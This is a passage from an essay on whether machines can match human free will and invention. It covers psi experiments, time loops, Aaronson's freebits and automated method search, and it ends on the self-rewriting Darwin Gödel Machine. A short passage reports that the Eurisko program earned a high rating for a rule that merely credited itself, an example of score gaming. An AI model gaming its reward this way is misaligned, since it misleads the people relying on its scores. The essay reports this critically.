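Researchers can make cheating harder by letting a computer choose the targets and record the guesses. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments of this kind with over 1,000 participants, and all but one gave statistically significant results. In Experiment 1, 100 Cornell University students each made 36 guesses about which of two curtains on a screen had a picture behind it. They thought the picture was already in place, but the computer chose its side only after they had guessed, so the experiment tested precognition rather than clairvoyance.

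When the picture was erotic, the students chose the correct side in 53.1 per cent of 1,560 guesses, about 48 more than half. Luck would produce a result at least that good about one time in a hundred. With other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time, about what they would get by luck.

Odds of one in a hundred are weak support for a claim that conflicts with known physics. Rouder and Morey reanalysed Bem's data using Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results are if people can feel the future with how probable they are if people cannot. The factor for erotic pictures was only 1.57. Someone who had put the odds against precognition at a million to one before seeing this result should still have put them at about 640,000 to one afterwards.

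Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in ten laboratories with more people and stricter controls, and reported the results in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*. A panel of 29 researchers agreed on the procedure in advance; 15 of them, including Bem, accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 did not. The software sent the guesses directly to a public data store, where any later change would leave a trace, and outside auditors checked the work. The 2,115 participants were right in 49.89 per cent of 37,836 guesses with erotic pictures. That is about 40 fewer correct guesses than chance predicts, whereas Bem's rate would have produced almost 1,200 more.

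In *The Transparent Psi Project*, French, one of the sceptics on the panel, writes that he expected the result to make headlines but saw none. He quotes the researchers as concluding that the result neither confirms nor contradicts extrasensory perception in general. That conclusion is fair, because they designed the study to detect a success rate of 51 per cent or more and could easily have missed a much smaller effect.

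### A machine takes the test

In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (2025), Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues looked for smaller effects. Their 26,483 participants made 420,472 guesses with erotic pictures in three online studies. Study 1 included 37,836 guesses, the same number as the 2023 project, because the researchers adopted that project's first planned stopping point. They did not reuse the earlier data. The people in Study 1 took part from their own computers, and their success rate was different. Study 1 also included a second set of 37,836 guesses from "mixed" sessions, in which the screen stayed grey on half of the trials even when the guess was right. The total of 420,472 includes both sets.

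The researchers also repeated every part of the project with a random number generator in place of the human guesser, which is very nearly the comparison Turing imagined.

| Test | Guesses by each | People right (%) | Generator right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, standard sessions | 37,836 | 49.48 | 49.98 |
| Study 1, mixed sessions | 37,836 | 50.10 | 49.93 |
| Study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65 | 50.17 |
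| Study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07 | 49.83 |
| All guesses | 420,472 | 49.89 | 49.96 |

An interrogator could not have used these scores to tell people from machines. In Study 2 the generator scored higher than the people, whose score was low enough that luck would produce one so far from 50 per cent only about once in 77 attempts. The researchers had planned this test in advance because people had also scored low in the standard sessions of Study 1. Study 3 was larger and found no such effect, and Walleczek and colleagues consider a false positive more plausible than the idea that participants used precognition to avoid the pictures.

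Both projects used an algorithm to choose the side for the picture. Bem explains that the starting number of such an algorithm determines every later choice. A program with the algorithm and its starting number could therefore have predicted every picture's position without precognition, just as someone who knew Turing's hidden rule could predict a machine that looked random. The participants did not have that information, so their guesses were still a fair test.

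### The ganzfeld experiments

Another kind of experiment, the ganzfeld test (German for "whole field"), has given more favourable results. The participant relaxes in a chair under red light, with half a table-tennis ball over each eye, and hears steady noise through headphones. For 15 to 30 minutes they describe whatever comes to mind. They then try to pick the target picture or video clip from a small set, usually of four. In telepathy tests, a partner in a distant room has been looking at the target. In clairvoyance tests nobody has looked at it, and in precognition tests the target is chosen later.

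Tressoldi and Storm (2024), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, combined 113 results from 78 studies published between 1974 and 2020. They calculated an effect size for each result by dividing the number of standard deviations above chance by the square root of the number of guesses. Turing's man, for example, would have an effect size of 3.46 / √400, or about 0.17. Their average was about 0.08, which in a test with four choices would mean about 28.5 per cent correct guesses instead of 25. They also give a larger figure, 6.8 percentage points above chance, but that appears to be an average that gives small studies the same weight as large ones.

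Even these results offer little support for clairvoyance. The clairvoyance tests had an average effect size of 0.04 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.04 to 0.13), which is consistent with no effect. The average for telepathy was 0.08 (0.03 to 0.14). Only five results concerned precognition.

Studies with positive results may also have been more likely to be published. Tressoldi and Storm calculate that publication would have to favour positive results by at least four to one to reduce the average effect to 0.01. They consider this unlikely because journals in the field accept negative results, but they concede that moderate bias could account for the effect. Walleczek and colleagues criticise a recent meta-analysis by the same pair, apparently this one, because most of its studies were exploratory and about 40 per cent had not been peer-reviewed. Researchers who have not fixed their analysis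 in advance can choose, even unintentionally, the one that gives the best result.

The history of Bem's experiment is another reason for caution. A combined analysis of 14 studies also supported his result, but much larger tests with a fixed plan then found no effect. Tressoldi led one of the ten laboratories in the 2023 project, and he and Storm recommend that project as a model for ganzfeld research. A large ganzfeld test of that kind would be far more informative than another average of old studies.

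### Would clairvoyance come from free will?

Even if better experiments established clairvoyance, they would not show that free will caused it. Walleczek and colleagues point out that no published study has identified the source of an unusual score, so researchers could not say that the source was a mental power, let alone which one.

Knowing a hidden card also seems more like seeing than choosing. A person can choose whether to look at a card, but not which suit she sees. If a clairvoyant says "hearts" because the card is a heart, the card determines her answer much as it would determine a camera's picture. Some alleged precognition, if genuine, would be an involuntary reaction. Bem cites experiments in which people's bodies supposedly showed signs of arousal a few seconds before a computer selected an erotic or disturbing picture, and two similar studies with animals.

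A libertarian could still say that only a being with free will can receive such information, but none of the experiments described here tested that further claim.

### Could a machine be clairvoyant?

A program in a sealed computer cannot tell the suit of a card on the table, and neither can a blindfolded person. Neither failure has anything to do with free will. The person needs to take off the blindfold, and the computer needs a camera. This is consistent with the simulation argument, whose conclusion is about a computer with suitable sensors.

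Clairvoyance would be another source of information. If some unknown physical signal carried a card's suit to the brain, engineers could in principle build a detector for the signal and connect it to a program, though they might have to copy the relevant part of the brain to do so. A detector no better than Turing's man would need many readings of the same card to be reliable, but a program could add them up.

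Even if the source of the information were not physical, the information would have to change what happens in someone's neurons before she could say "hearts". Whatever changed her neurons might also be able to influence a random number generator, as Turing feared. But if it acted only on living brains, people would have a capacity that no machine could have, and the conclusion of the simulation argument would be false.

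This position is coherent, and researchers could look for evidence of it by having people and generators guess the same targets. Walleczek and colleagues used a generator as a control because they assumed it has no precognition. People would have to beat the generator reliably to support the claim about living brains, and in the group's tests they did not.

### Messages from the future

Precognition might help with calculation as well as with guessing. If the student could foresee what her computer will print tomorrow, she would have the answer a day early, but the computer would still have to compute it. She also could not learn this way that a program never stops, because no printout would ever show this.

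A loop in time would be more powerful. A "closed timelike curve" is a path through space and time that leads back into its own past. Gödel showed in 1949 that general relativity allows such paths in some possible universes, though nobody has found one. They seem to lead to contradictions. Suppose a machine receives a 0 or a 1 from its own future and then sends back the opposite. If it receives 0, it sends 1, but what it sends is what it received, so it must have received 1. Lloyd's contrarian has the same problem when it has to predict itself.

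In 1991 Deutsch suggested requiring only that the probabilities be the same at both ends of the loop. If the machine receives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, it will also send each of them half the time, and there is no contradiction.

Under this rule, a computer could open a combination lock with 10,000 possible codes by trying just one. It receives a code from the future and tries it. If the lock opens, it sends the same code back. If not, it sends back the next code in order. Suppose the right code is 4831. Any probability of receiving a different code would move to the next code on each trip round the loop until it reached 4831, where it would stay. The codes received and the codes sent back therefore have the same probabilities only if the computer is certain to receive 4831.

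Aaronson and the computer scientist John Watrous proved in 2008 that, if the messages were of moderate length, a computer with a loop of this kind could quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in the board game Hex on a very large board. A quantum computer with such a loop could quickly solve only the same problems. All these problems are computable, so the loop would save time without making any new function computable.

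In 2016 Aaronson, Mohammad Bavarian and Giulio Gueltrini removed the limit on the length of the messages, and the result was quite different. With unlimited messages, a computer could solve the halting problem. A simplified version of their method uses a loop that carries a whole number n:

1. The computer receives n from the future and runs the program in question for n steps.
2. If the program has stopped by then, the computer sends n back unchanged.
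3. If it has not stopped, the computer tosses a coin. It sends back n + 1 for heads and 1 for tails.

If the program never stops, the only probabilities that are the same at both ends are 1/2 for the number 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. Tails comes up half of the time and sends back a 1, and heads turns each number into the next with half its probability, which gives the same series again. If the program instead stops after 1,000 steps, a number below 1,000 might go back to 1 many times, but a long enough run of heads would eventually take it up to 1,000, where it would stay. The probability of receiving a number below 1,000 must therefore be zero. So the computer only needs to run the program for n steps, where n is the number it received, because a program that has not stopped by then never will.

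Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini also proved that such a loop lets a computer solve exactly the problems it could solve with an oracle for the halting problem. If nature contained loops like this, an ordinary computer could not simulate every physical process, and premise 3 of the simulation argument would be false. But these theorems are about computers, so a machine connected to the loop would have the extra power, and a person could use that power by reading the machine's screen, whether or not she had free will.

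Even if the effect Bem reported were real, it would be a very poor substitute for such a loop. If each person guessed correctly 53.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 1,400 people would have to guess the same future coin toss for the majority to be right 99 times in 100. A program that counted their votes could then predict the result as accurately as the majority did.

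## Brain states that cannot be copied

If engineers could copy the student's brain today and run the copy faster than she lives, they could learn what she will do tomorrow. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, asks whether quantum mechanics puts any interesting limit on an outsider's ability to scan, copy and predict a particular human brain. The scan has to leave her unharmed, because a prediction of what she will do is of little use if the scan kills her. Aaronson argues that known physics and biology are consistent with either answer, and that nobody yet knows which is right.

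A laptop is easy to copy because it stores each 0 or 1 in the behaviour of a great many electrons, so small disturbances make no difference. Perhaps everything that matters to memory and thought in a brain likewise lies in large-scale features, such as the strengths of synapses, and smaller events only add noise with known probabilities. Aaronson calls this a "clean digital abstraction layer". If brains have one, a good enough scanner could record it, and a program could then predict what the student will do as well as anyone can predict when a radioactive atom will decay. But if some of her decisions depend on the quantum states of single particles, no scanner, however well engineered, could copy everything those decisions depend on.

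### The no-cloning theorem

The simplest quantum system is a qubit, which gives either 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Before the measurement it can be in a superposition, written

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

If α and β are real numbers, measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability α² and 1 with probability β². The measurement also leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so α and β are lost and the experimenter learns only a single 0 or 1.

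A machine might try to copy the qubit without measuring it. The proof that this is impossible uses the fact that quantum processes are linear. If a process turns state X into X′ and state Y into Y′, it turns αX + βY into αX′ + βY′. Suppose a copier takes a qubit and a blank, which starts as |0⟩, and works correctly on plain 0s and 1s:

|0⟩|0⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩

|1⟩|0⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Linearity then determines what it does to a superposition:

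(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)|0⟩ → α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩

Two true copies would instead be in the state

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩

The results match only if αβ = 0, which means that the qubit started as a plain 0 or 1. So no machine can copy every quantum state. An experimenter could easily detect the failure by measuring the copier's two qubits. If α² and β² are both 1/2, they always agree, whereas two true copies would disagree half the time.

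The theorem still allows someone who already knows α and β to make as many qubits in that state as she likes. It also allows quantum teleportation, which recreates an unknown state somewhere else but destroys the original. Nor does it rule out an approximate simulation like the one of the fly's brain. But Aaronson points out that, because of the theorem, an object can interact with the world in complicated ways while the information needed to predict its behaviour remains inaccessible.

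### Ignorance without probabilities

Even if nobody can copy a brain state, a forecaster may still know the odds of each action, as physicists know the odds of radioactive decay. Aaronson thinks such accurate odds would threaten free will just as much as certainty would. If an outsider could always give the right probability that the student will try a proof by contradiction, Aaronson would see little reason to call her will free.

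He is therefore interested in Knightian uncertainty, a different kind of ignorance, in which nobody can assign objective probabilities to the outcomes. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. For example, the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls is 1/2, but it is hard to say what the probability is if a stranger filled the bag for reasons of his own.

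Many statisticians would say that she should choose a probability anyway. Their Dutch book argument is that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Aaronson replies that such arguments assume a rational person will take at least one side of any bet. But she might pay no more than 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ball is red, and refuse to sell one for less than 60. She would not bet at prices in between, so she could not be led into a sure loss.

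The bag is only an analogy, because someone could look inside it. Aaronson's argument requires ignorance that nobody could remove, even in principle, without disturbing the thing they want to predict.

### Freebits from the early universe

Anyone who knows a qubit's quantum state can calculate the odds of every measurement result. But the state may be unknown, and there may be no odds for what it is. Aaronson finds only one source of such uncertainty in current physics that could be both fundamental and relevant to human choices: the microscopic details of the universe's initial state. He calls a qubit a "freebit" if it carries this uncertainty into the present.

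A freebit has to be a qubit, since anyone can read an ordinary bit without changing it. It must also have no "past macroscopic determinant", Aaronson's term for a feature of its history from which someone could work out the odds of its measurement outcomes. A photon from a laser fails this test if someone could have measured the laser's settings beforehand and worked out the photon's state from them.

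Aaronson's main candidate is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that fills space. A photon of this radiation that reaches the Earth today has typically not interacted with matter since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. A reader of his blog objected that these photons last scattered off a hot gas that physicists understand well, which should have hidden anything from before then. Aaronson answered that physicists once made a similar argument about radiation from black holes, and that there is now evidence against it. He admitted that closer study of the gas might rule the photons out. He was also wary of proposing unknown particles as carriers, because any that interacted with brains often enough to matter would probably have shown up in experiments already.

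### From a photon to a decision

A freebit also has to make a difference to what someone does. Aaronson suggests how it might:

1. An electron in the student's brain absorbs a photon whose state is a freebit.
2. This slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near an ion channel, a pore that lets charged atoms into a neuron.
3. The channel opens when it would otherwise have stayed shut.
4. The extra charge takes the neuron over its threshold, and it fires.
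5. Other neurons fire as a result, and she tries a contradiction instead of carrying on.

Single photons of visible light can affect neurons, since cells in the retina respond to them. But a photon of the microwave background has several thousand times less energy than a visible photon, and roughly a fortieth of the energy that molecules at body temperature routinely exchange when they collide, so it could not force a channel open. At most, it could slightly change a long series of collisions that later opened one.

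Whether this is plausible depends partly on how long the change takes to grow. Suppose the photon makes a difference of one part in a trillion, which has to double about 40 times to become large. That takes 0.4 seconds if it doubles every 10 milliseconds, but 40 hours if it doubles once an hour, which is too late to affect the student's proof. The change also has to affect the rest of the world mainly through what she does. If the photon altered the weather and the weather altered her mood, it would hardly have been part of her decision. Aaronson expects biologists and physicists to know much more about both questions in about fifty years.

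Several discoveries would refute the picture. Neuroscientists might show that brains have a clean digital layer, or build a harmless scanner that gives accurate odds for people's choices. They might find that microscopic disturbances in the brain die away before they affect any decision. Cosmologists might find that every quantum state that reaches a brain has a past macroscopic determinant. If quantum mechanics turned out not to be exactly linear, the proof of the no-cloning theorem would no longer hold.

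*Quotes and Notes on Scott Aaronson*, a reader's commentary on the essay, adds that it is easy to shield someone from the microwave background. If its photons were the only freebits, a person who spent long enough in a shielded room should become predictable, unless her brain had stored some beforehand. Nobody has a scanner good enough to check this. Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture, and so far there is no evidence that freebits exist.

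### Choosing the past

Freebits alone would only make the student hard to predict. To connect them with freedom, Aaronson examines an idea he attributes to Carl Hoefer, Cristi Stoica and Turing. Physicists can run the basic laws backwards as well as forwards, so the exact present state of the world determines its past just as much as the past determines the present. Many microscopic pasts would fit everything that anyone has recorded. When the student decides, she may help determine which of these pasts was real.

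This would not let her change history, because she cannot alter a freebit once it has affected its surroundings and information about it is spreading outwards. Aaronson adds that one could instead stop talking about causes at the microscopic level.

A libertarian may find this disappointing, because the laws and the complete initial state still determine what the student does. Aaronson describes his own view as compatibilist. If the student's choice and an early quantum state always occur together, that does not show that the state depends on the choice, since the choice could just as well depend on the state.

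### Unpredictable people, weather and gerbils

An action can be unpredictable without being free. If a freebit made the student's arm jerk, nobody could have predicted the movement, but she would not have moved her arm freely. Aaronson agrees, and claims only that a free choice has to be unpredictable in the Knightian sense. He thinks science cannot settle whether a choice was hers, because whatever the evidence, a sceptic could attribute the choice to God or an impersonating demon. He may be right, but his account then leaves out whether the choice was hers, which is the part of free will that libertarians care about most.

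People are also often predictable. Lloyd's wife, for example, knew what he would order. Aaronson suggests that people may act freely only in a few decisions that shape their characters, an idea he takes from the philosopher Robert Kane. He also points out that investors and intelligence analysts are bad at predicting what people will do, but this is weak support for freebits because the analysts might do much better if they had more information of the ordinary kind.

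Another objection is that the weather is unpredictable too, and nobody thinks a storm has free will. Aaronson replies that brains seem "balanced on a knife-edge" between order and chaos. A brain as regular as a pendulum could do nothing interesting, and one as chaotic as the weather could not reason. This is a reason to find brains more interesting than storms, but it does not show that freebits have anything to do with reasoning.

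Aaronson thinks the most serious objection to freebits involves a gerbil. Suppose that engineers build an intelligent program that outsiders can predict completely, then connect it to a box with a gerbil inside. The program now uses the gerbil's movements in every decision. If the gerbil's brain contains freebits, nobody can predict the program anymore, but it seems absurd that a rodent could make it free. Aaronson replies that the engineers could replace the gerbil with another source of noise and the program would think as well as before. In a brain, it may be impossible to replace the source of unpredictability without damaging thought. When a blog reader asked about his dog, Aaronson said he would grant this kind of unpredictability even to a gerbil.

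Nobody knows whether the brain's noise and its intelligence are as hard to separate as this reply requires. Even if they are, engineers could try to build a machine in which they are just as hard to separate, perhaps from parts as delicate as neurons. If the microwave background carries freebits, engineers who wanted only those could connect an antenna to an ordinary computer.

Physicists may object that the universe began in an essentially random state, so even its microscopic details had known odds. Aaronson answers that nobody has a complete theory of gravity at that scale, so nobody knows what patterns the initial state might have contained. His answer leaves freebits possible but doesn't show that they are likely.

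Aaronson's larger concession is that if engineers could put a person into a superposition of two states of mind and then reverse the whole process, as they might with a quantum computer, she would have no Knightian freedom during the experiment. He doubts that this could happen to anything recognisably human, because traces of people's actions escape into space at the speed of light and nobody can recover them.

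### The free will theorem

In 2006 the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen published *The Free Will Theorem*, which is about pairs of particles that are far apart. An experimenter can measure a particle's squared spin along any axis, and always gets 0 or 1. Along three perpendicular axes the results are always two 1s and a 0, and the two particles give the same result along the same axis. *The Strong Free Will Theorem* (2008) uses a set of 33 axes for which no list of results fixed in advance obeys these rules. The result along one axis might instead depend on which other two axes the experimenter measures with it, but then information about her choice would have to reach the distant particle faster than light, which the theorem assumes is impossible. The theorem also assumes, roughly, that the past does not settle which axes the experimenters choose. It follows that the past does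 not settle the particles' results either. The theorem does not prove that experimenters are free in this sense, and *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) offers a proof that does not use their free choice. Nor does the theorem give people any special power, because any particle of the right kind would be free in the same sense. The results also follow the probabilities of quantum mechanics, so a program with a random element can simulate them.

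### Copying a person and reproducing a capacity

Aaronson treats whether a machine could copy a particular person as a separate question from whether one could pass the Turing test. To pass the test, a program only has to behave like a human being, not like the student in particular. Even if freebits made a perfect forecast of her impossible, it would not follow that she had a skill no program could have.

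Suppose Anna and Boris are equally strong chess players. In a position with three equally good moves, Anna would advance a pawn and Boris would move a knight, so his choices don't reliably predict hers. A program of the same strength might choose the third move. It would reproduce their ability to win games without being a copy of either player.

Even a program that matched Anna's odds exactly would seldom repeat her games. Suppose that in positions like this she chooses the three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program does the same. The probability that they choose the same move is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The probability that they do so ten times in a row is 0.38¹⁰, or about one in 16,000.

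If freebits influence Anna's choices, there may be no probabilities for the program to match, so it could not count as a simulation of her. But it could still play any of the three moves, and since they are equally good, it would win just as often. Premise 3 of the simulation argument requires only enough accuracy to reproduce the capacity, and a program can play chess well without choosing the same move as Anna from several equally good ones. A program also does not need to copy the student's brain to use her method of proof.

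Freebits would give Anna a special skill only if they led her to good moves that no program could find. No such moves exist in chess, because the game is finite and a program with enough time could work out the best move in every position. When a position has only one winning move, freebits cannot affect the choice of a player who always finds it. Aaronson does not suggest that freebits would guide people to good choices in anything else. He says they might only prevent prediction, without explaining any of the brain's organisation.

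## Programs that invent methods

Proof by contradiction is easy to teach, and a program can follow the same steps as a student. But somebody had to invent the technique, and people who doubt that computers can match humans are often thinking of invention.

### Asking how people do it

In his 1950 paper, Turing wrote that to make a machine imitate a human calculator in some complex operation, one asks the person how they do it and translates the answer into a table of instructions.

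The recipe works even for a surprising method, once someone has found it. To multiply 23 by 41, schoolchildren multiply each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which takes four small multiplications. Two n-digit numbers take n². The computer scientist Leonid Levin recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov challenged his seminar about whether anyone could do better, and that Anatoly Karatsuba soon found an unexpected way. His method needs only three small multiplications here: 2 × 4 = 8 for the tens digits, 3 × 1 = 3 for the units digits, and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25 for the sums of the digits. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, and 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. On very long numbers, repeating this on ever smaller pieces saves a great deal of work. Although it took a gifted mathematician to find the method,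 any programmer can now write it down.

Turing did not turn his recipe into a general argument about invention. The following argument is a reconstruction that starts from his remark:

1. If people can state a method as exact steps, a programmer can turn those steps into a program.
2. If people have a skill they cannot state, a program may be able to learn it from examples. If that fails, a computer could simulate the brain of someone who has the skill.
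3. A way of inventing methods is a way of finding out which new methods work, so it is itself an epistemic method.
4. Therefore a program could copy any epistemic method people use, including whatever they do to invent new ones.

Step 1 covers fewer methods than it seems to, because people often state their methods loosely. Scientists say they prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but they may disagree about which is simplest. Ray Solomonoff, whose work Levin describes, gave this rule an exact form in which a hypothesis becomes exponentially less likely as its shortest description gets longer. If each extra bit halves the probability, a hypothesis that takes three more bits to describe than another is one-eighth as probable. A program can use a rule like this, at least approximately, but it may not choose the same hypothesis as an experienced scientist, and a programmer would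 need step 2 to copy her judgement.

### Skills that nobody can state

The student may be unable to say why she gave up on the direct argument when she did. A neural network could still learn from records of thousands of stuck students which signs usually came before a successful change of method, without anyone having to know the rule. But it might learn the wrong rule. For example, if all the records came from problems about whole numbers, it might give up too early in geometry.

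Simulating a brain is the last resort, and it depends on the simulation argument, so a libertarian who thinks free choices follow no laws will reject this part of step 2. But that objection applies only to skills that nobody can state and no program can learn from examples, and it is hard to name a skill that is certainly one of these.

Marvin Minsky, who also co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought there was little difference between inventing a method and using one, although the two feel different enough that step 3 may seem like a trick with words. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he argues that a genius has an unusual combination of ordinary qualities, such as intense interest, craftsmanship and stubbornness, and has perhaps also come across better ways to learn. A child might rearrange how it learns, much as another child rearranges building blocks, and each improvement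 would make the next easier to find. Minsky offers no measurements to support this guess about childhood.

Minsky's examples of programs are more useful. In 1961 James Slagle wrote one that solved calculus problems as well as college students could, using only about a hundred facts. Most were rules of algebra, but some were for guessing which of two problems was easier. A rule for deciding what to try next is as easy to program as a rule of algebra, once somebody has thought of it. Minsky admitted in 1982 that nobody yet knew how to make programs improve themselves in interesting ways.

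### Playing with memories

Some inventions begin with an accident rather than a method. A program with a random element can have accidents too, but most random changes to a good procedure ruin it. In *On machine creativity and the notion of free will* (2018), the physicist Hans Briegel proposes a way to make chance more useful.

His artificial agent stores short episodes from its past, called clips, in a network. A perception activates one clip, which activates a neighbouring clip with a certain probability, and so on until a clip triggers an action. Rewards make successful transitions more likely in future. The agent can also alter or combine clips, so before it acts it can rehearse episodes that never happened. If the student worked like this, a memory of assuming the opposite in a detective puzzle might combine with a memory of simplifying fractions, and she would try something she had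 never done before.

Briegel agrees that random action is not free action. He thinks chance helps his agent because it produces variations on what the agent has already learned. He calls the result a primitive form of creativity and freedom that is consistent with physical law, and does not claim to explain conscious choice. A libertarian can say that this is not the freedom they mean. But Briegel's agent shows that a machine can do more than repeat its past while still using what it has learned.

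### A method only a free being could use

Some method might still require libertarian free will. For example, when the student is stuck, she might make a choice that nothing determines and that has no fixed probability, and this choice might lead her to the right idea.

If other people can check a researcher's results, a program can search for results that pass the same check without copying whatever went on in her mind. It can go through possible proofs in order or, if it has a laboratory, propose one experiment after another. If a result that would pass exists and the program can eventually reach it, her free will can at most have helped her find it sooner.

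If nobody can check the student's results, it is unclear why anyone, including her, should trust them. She may feel certain, but Frege presumably felt certain of his system too. She could point out that her earlier results were right, but that means people were able to check those.

This argument does not prove that no method needs free will. If someone had a long record of correct answers, like the woman with the supposed oracle, it might be reasonable to believe their next answer even if nobody could check it. Nobody has such a record, but one would be convincing evidence for a method that needs free will.

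### Checking is easier than finding

Saving time can matter a great deal. Anyone can check in a minute that 101 × 103 = 10,403, but someone given only 10,403 who looks for its factors by trying primes in order will fail 25 times before reaching 101. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method could find those primes from their product on an ordinary computer in any reasonable time.

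Nobody has proved that finding the factors has to be this hard. Levin warns that common sense is a poor guide to such questions, citing Karatsuba's discovery as an example. But if a program needs longer than the age of the universe to find a proof that the student finds in an afternoon, it does not have her ability in any useful sense. So a defender of free will could claim that people search quickly because they are free.

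### Searching through every program

A program can search for a method that produces answers instead of searching for one answer at a time. Chedid (2017) explains in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* that Levin published a way to do this in 1973 for problems whose answers a program can check.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, introduces the idea behind Levin's search with two programs. Someone who does not know which of them will solve a problem faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin's search does the same with all possible programs. There are infinitely many, so they cannot get equal shares of the time. A program l bits long gets 1/2ˡ of it, so shorter programs get more. To keep the shares from adding up to more than the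 whole, the search uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

When a program produces an output, the search checks it and carries on if it is wrong. It does not have to know which programs ever stop, because a program that runs for ever uses up only its own share. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the total time as at most

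2ˡ × t

where l is the length of any program that solves the problem and t is the time needed to run it and check its answer. Suppose that the right program has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, including the check. Its share is one step in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so the search takes about a billion steps. The table shows what happens with longer programs, on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

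| Length of program | Steps needed by the search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 38 billion years |

Eighty bits is about ten characters of ordinary text, and most useful programs are far longer.

Even so, the factor 2ˡ depends on the method and not on the size of the problem. If some program solves a kind of problem quickly, Levin's search solves those problems within a fixed multiple of the same time, without being given that program. In principle, then, a simple rule can do the work of inventing a method.

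Hutter designed a related procedure that also works when answers are hard to check. It searches for proofs that a program does what is wanted within a certain time. On large enough inputs, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program that has such proofs, but it also needs a fixed amount of extra time that at least doubles with every extra bit in the proof. He also says that it does not help at all with poorly specified problems, which make up a good deal of research.

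Levin suspects that people have something better built in, namely efficient guessing algorithms that work on almost anything. His reason is that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's theorem. He admits that this is only a feeling. Such algorithms would explain why people search so quickly, since a good guesser tries promising ideas early, and this explanation doesn't require their choices to be free. Programmers can do something similar by not searching everything. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that Levin's search has inspired practical methods that cover only a limited set of programs, with very little slowdown.

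### AM and Eurisko

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, then at Stanford University, wrote AM, a program that used rules of thumb to decide what to try first. It started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM arrived at whole numbers, then multiplication and divisors, and then numbers with very few divisors, which include the primes. It also came across Goldbach's conjecture.

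Critics later found that AM did not work quite as Lenat had described. Lenat and John Seely Brown came to think that AM owed much of its success to its programming language, Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics. AM's discoveries dwindled once its concepts had moved too far from the ones its rules suited.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could therefore change its rules as well as its concepts. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament of a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat thought he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit and Eurisko 40. Eurisko also produced a rule that got one of the highest ratings in the system, although all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers of valuable rules. A program that invents methods to earn a high score may find ways to raise the score without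 doing the task that the score is meant to measure.

### Language models that guess

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, gets its guesses from a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. The language model changes some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the new versions. The best become the starting point for further changes. Levin's search tries every program of a given length, but a language model has learned from human code and proposes changes that have some chance of working.

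One of AlphaEvolve's results resembles Karatsuba's. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two four-by-four matrices, it needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers instead of the usual 64. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that case in 56 years. The company also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, also lists practical uses such as scheduling work in data centres and designing circuits.

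AlphaEvolve is a method for inventing methods, and other people have copied the approach. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine tests. This is step 3 of the copying argument in practice, but it is the easy case because engineers had already written the copied method as a program.

People still do much of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve has to describe the problem and usually provides a simple first program. Subject experts spent months working out what to ask for, because early results revealed requirements they had not thought to state.

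### A program that changes itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the program that invents methods also rewrites itself. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

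The system started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. Its only tools were one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies records of its test results, proposes a new feature for itself, and edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a better one later.

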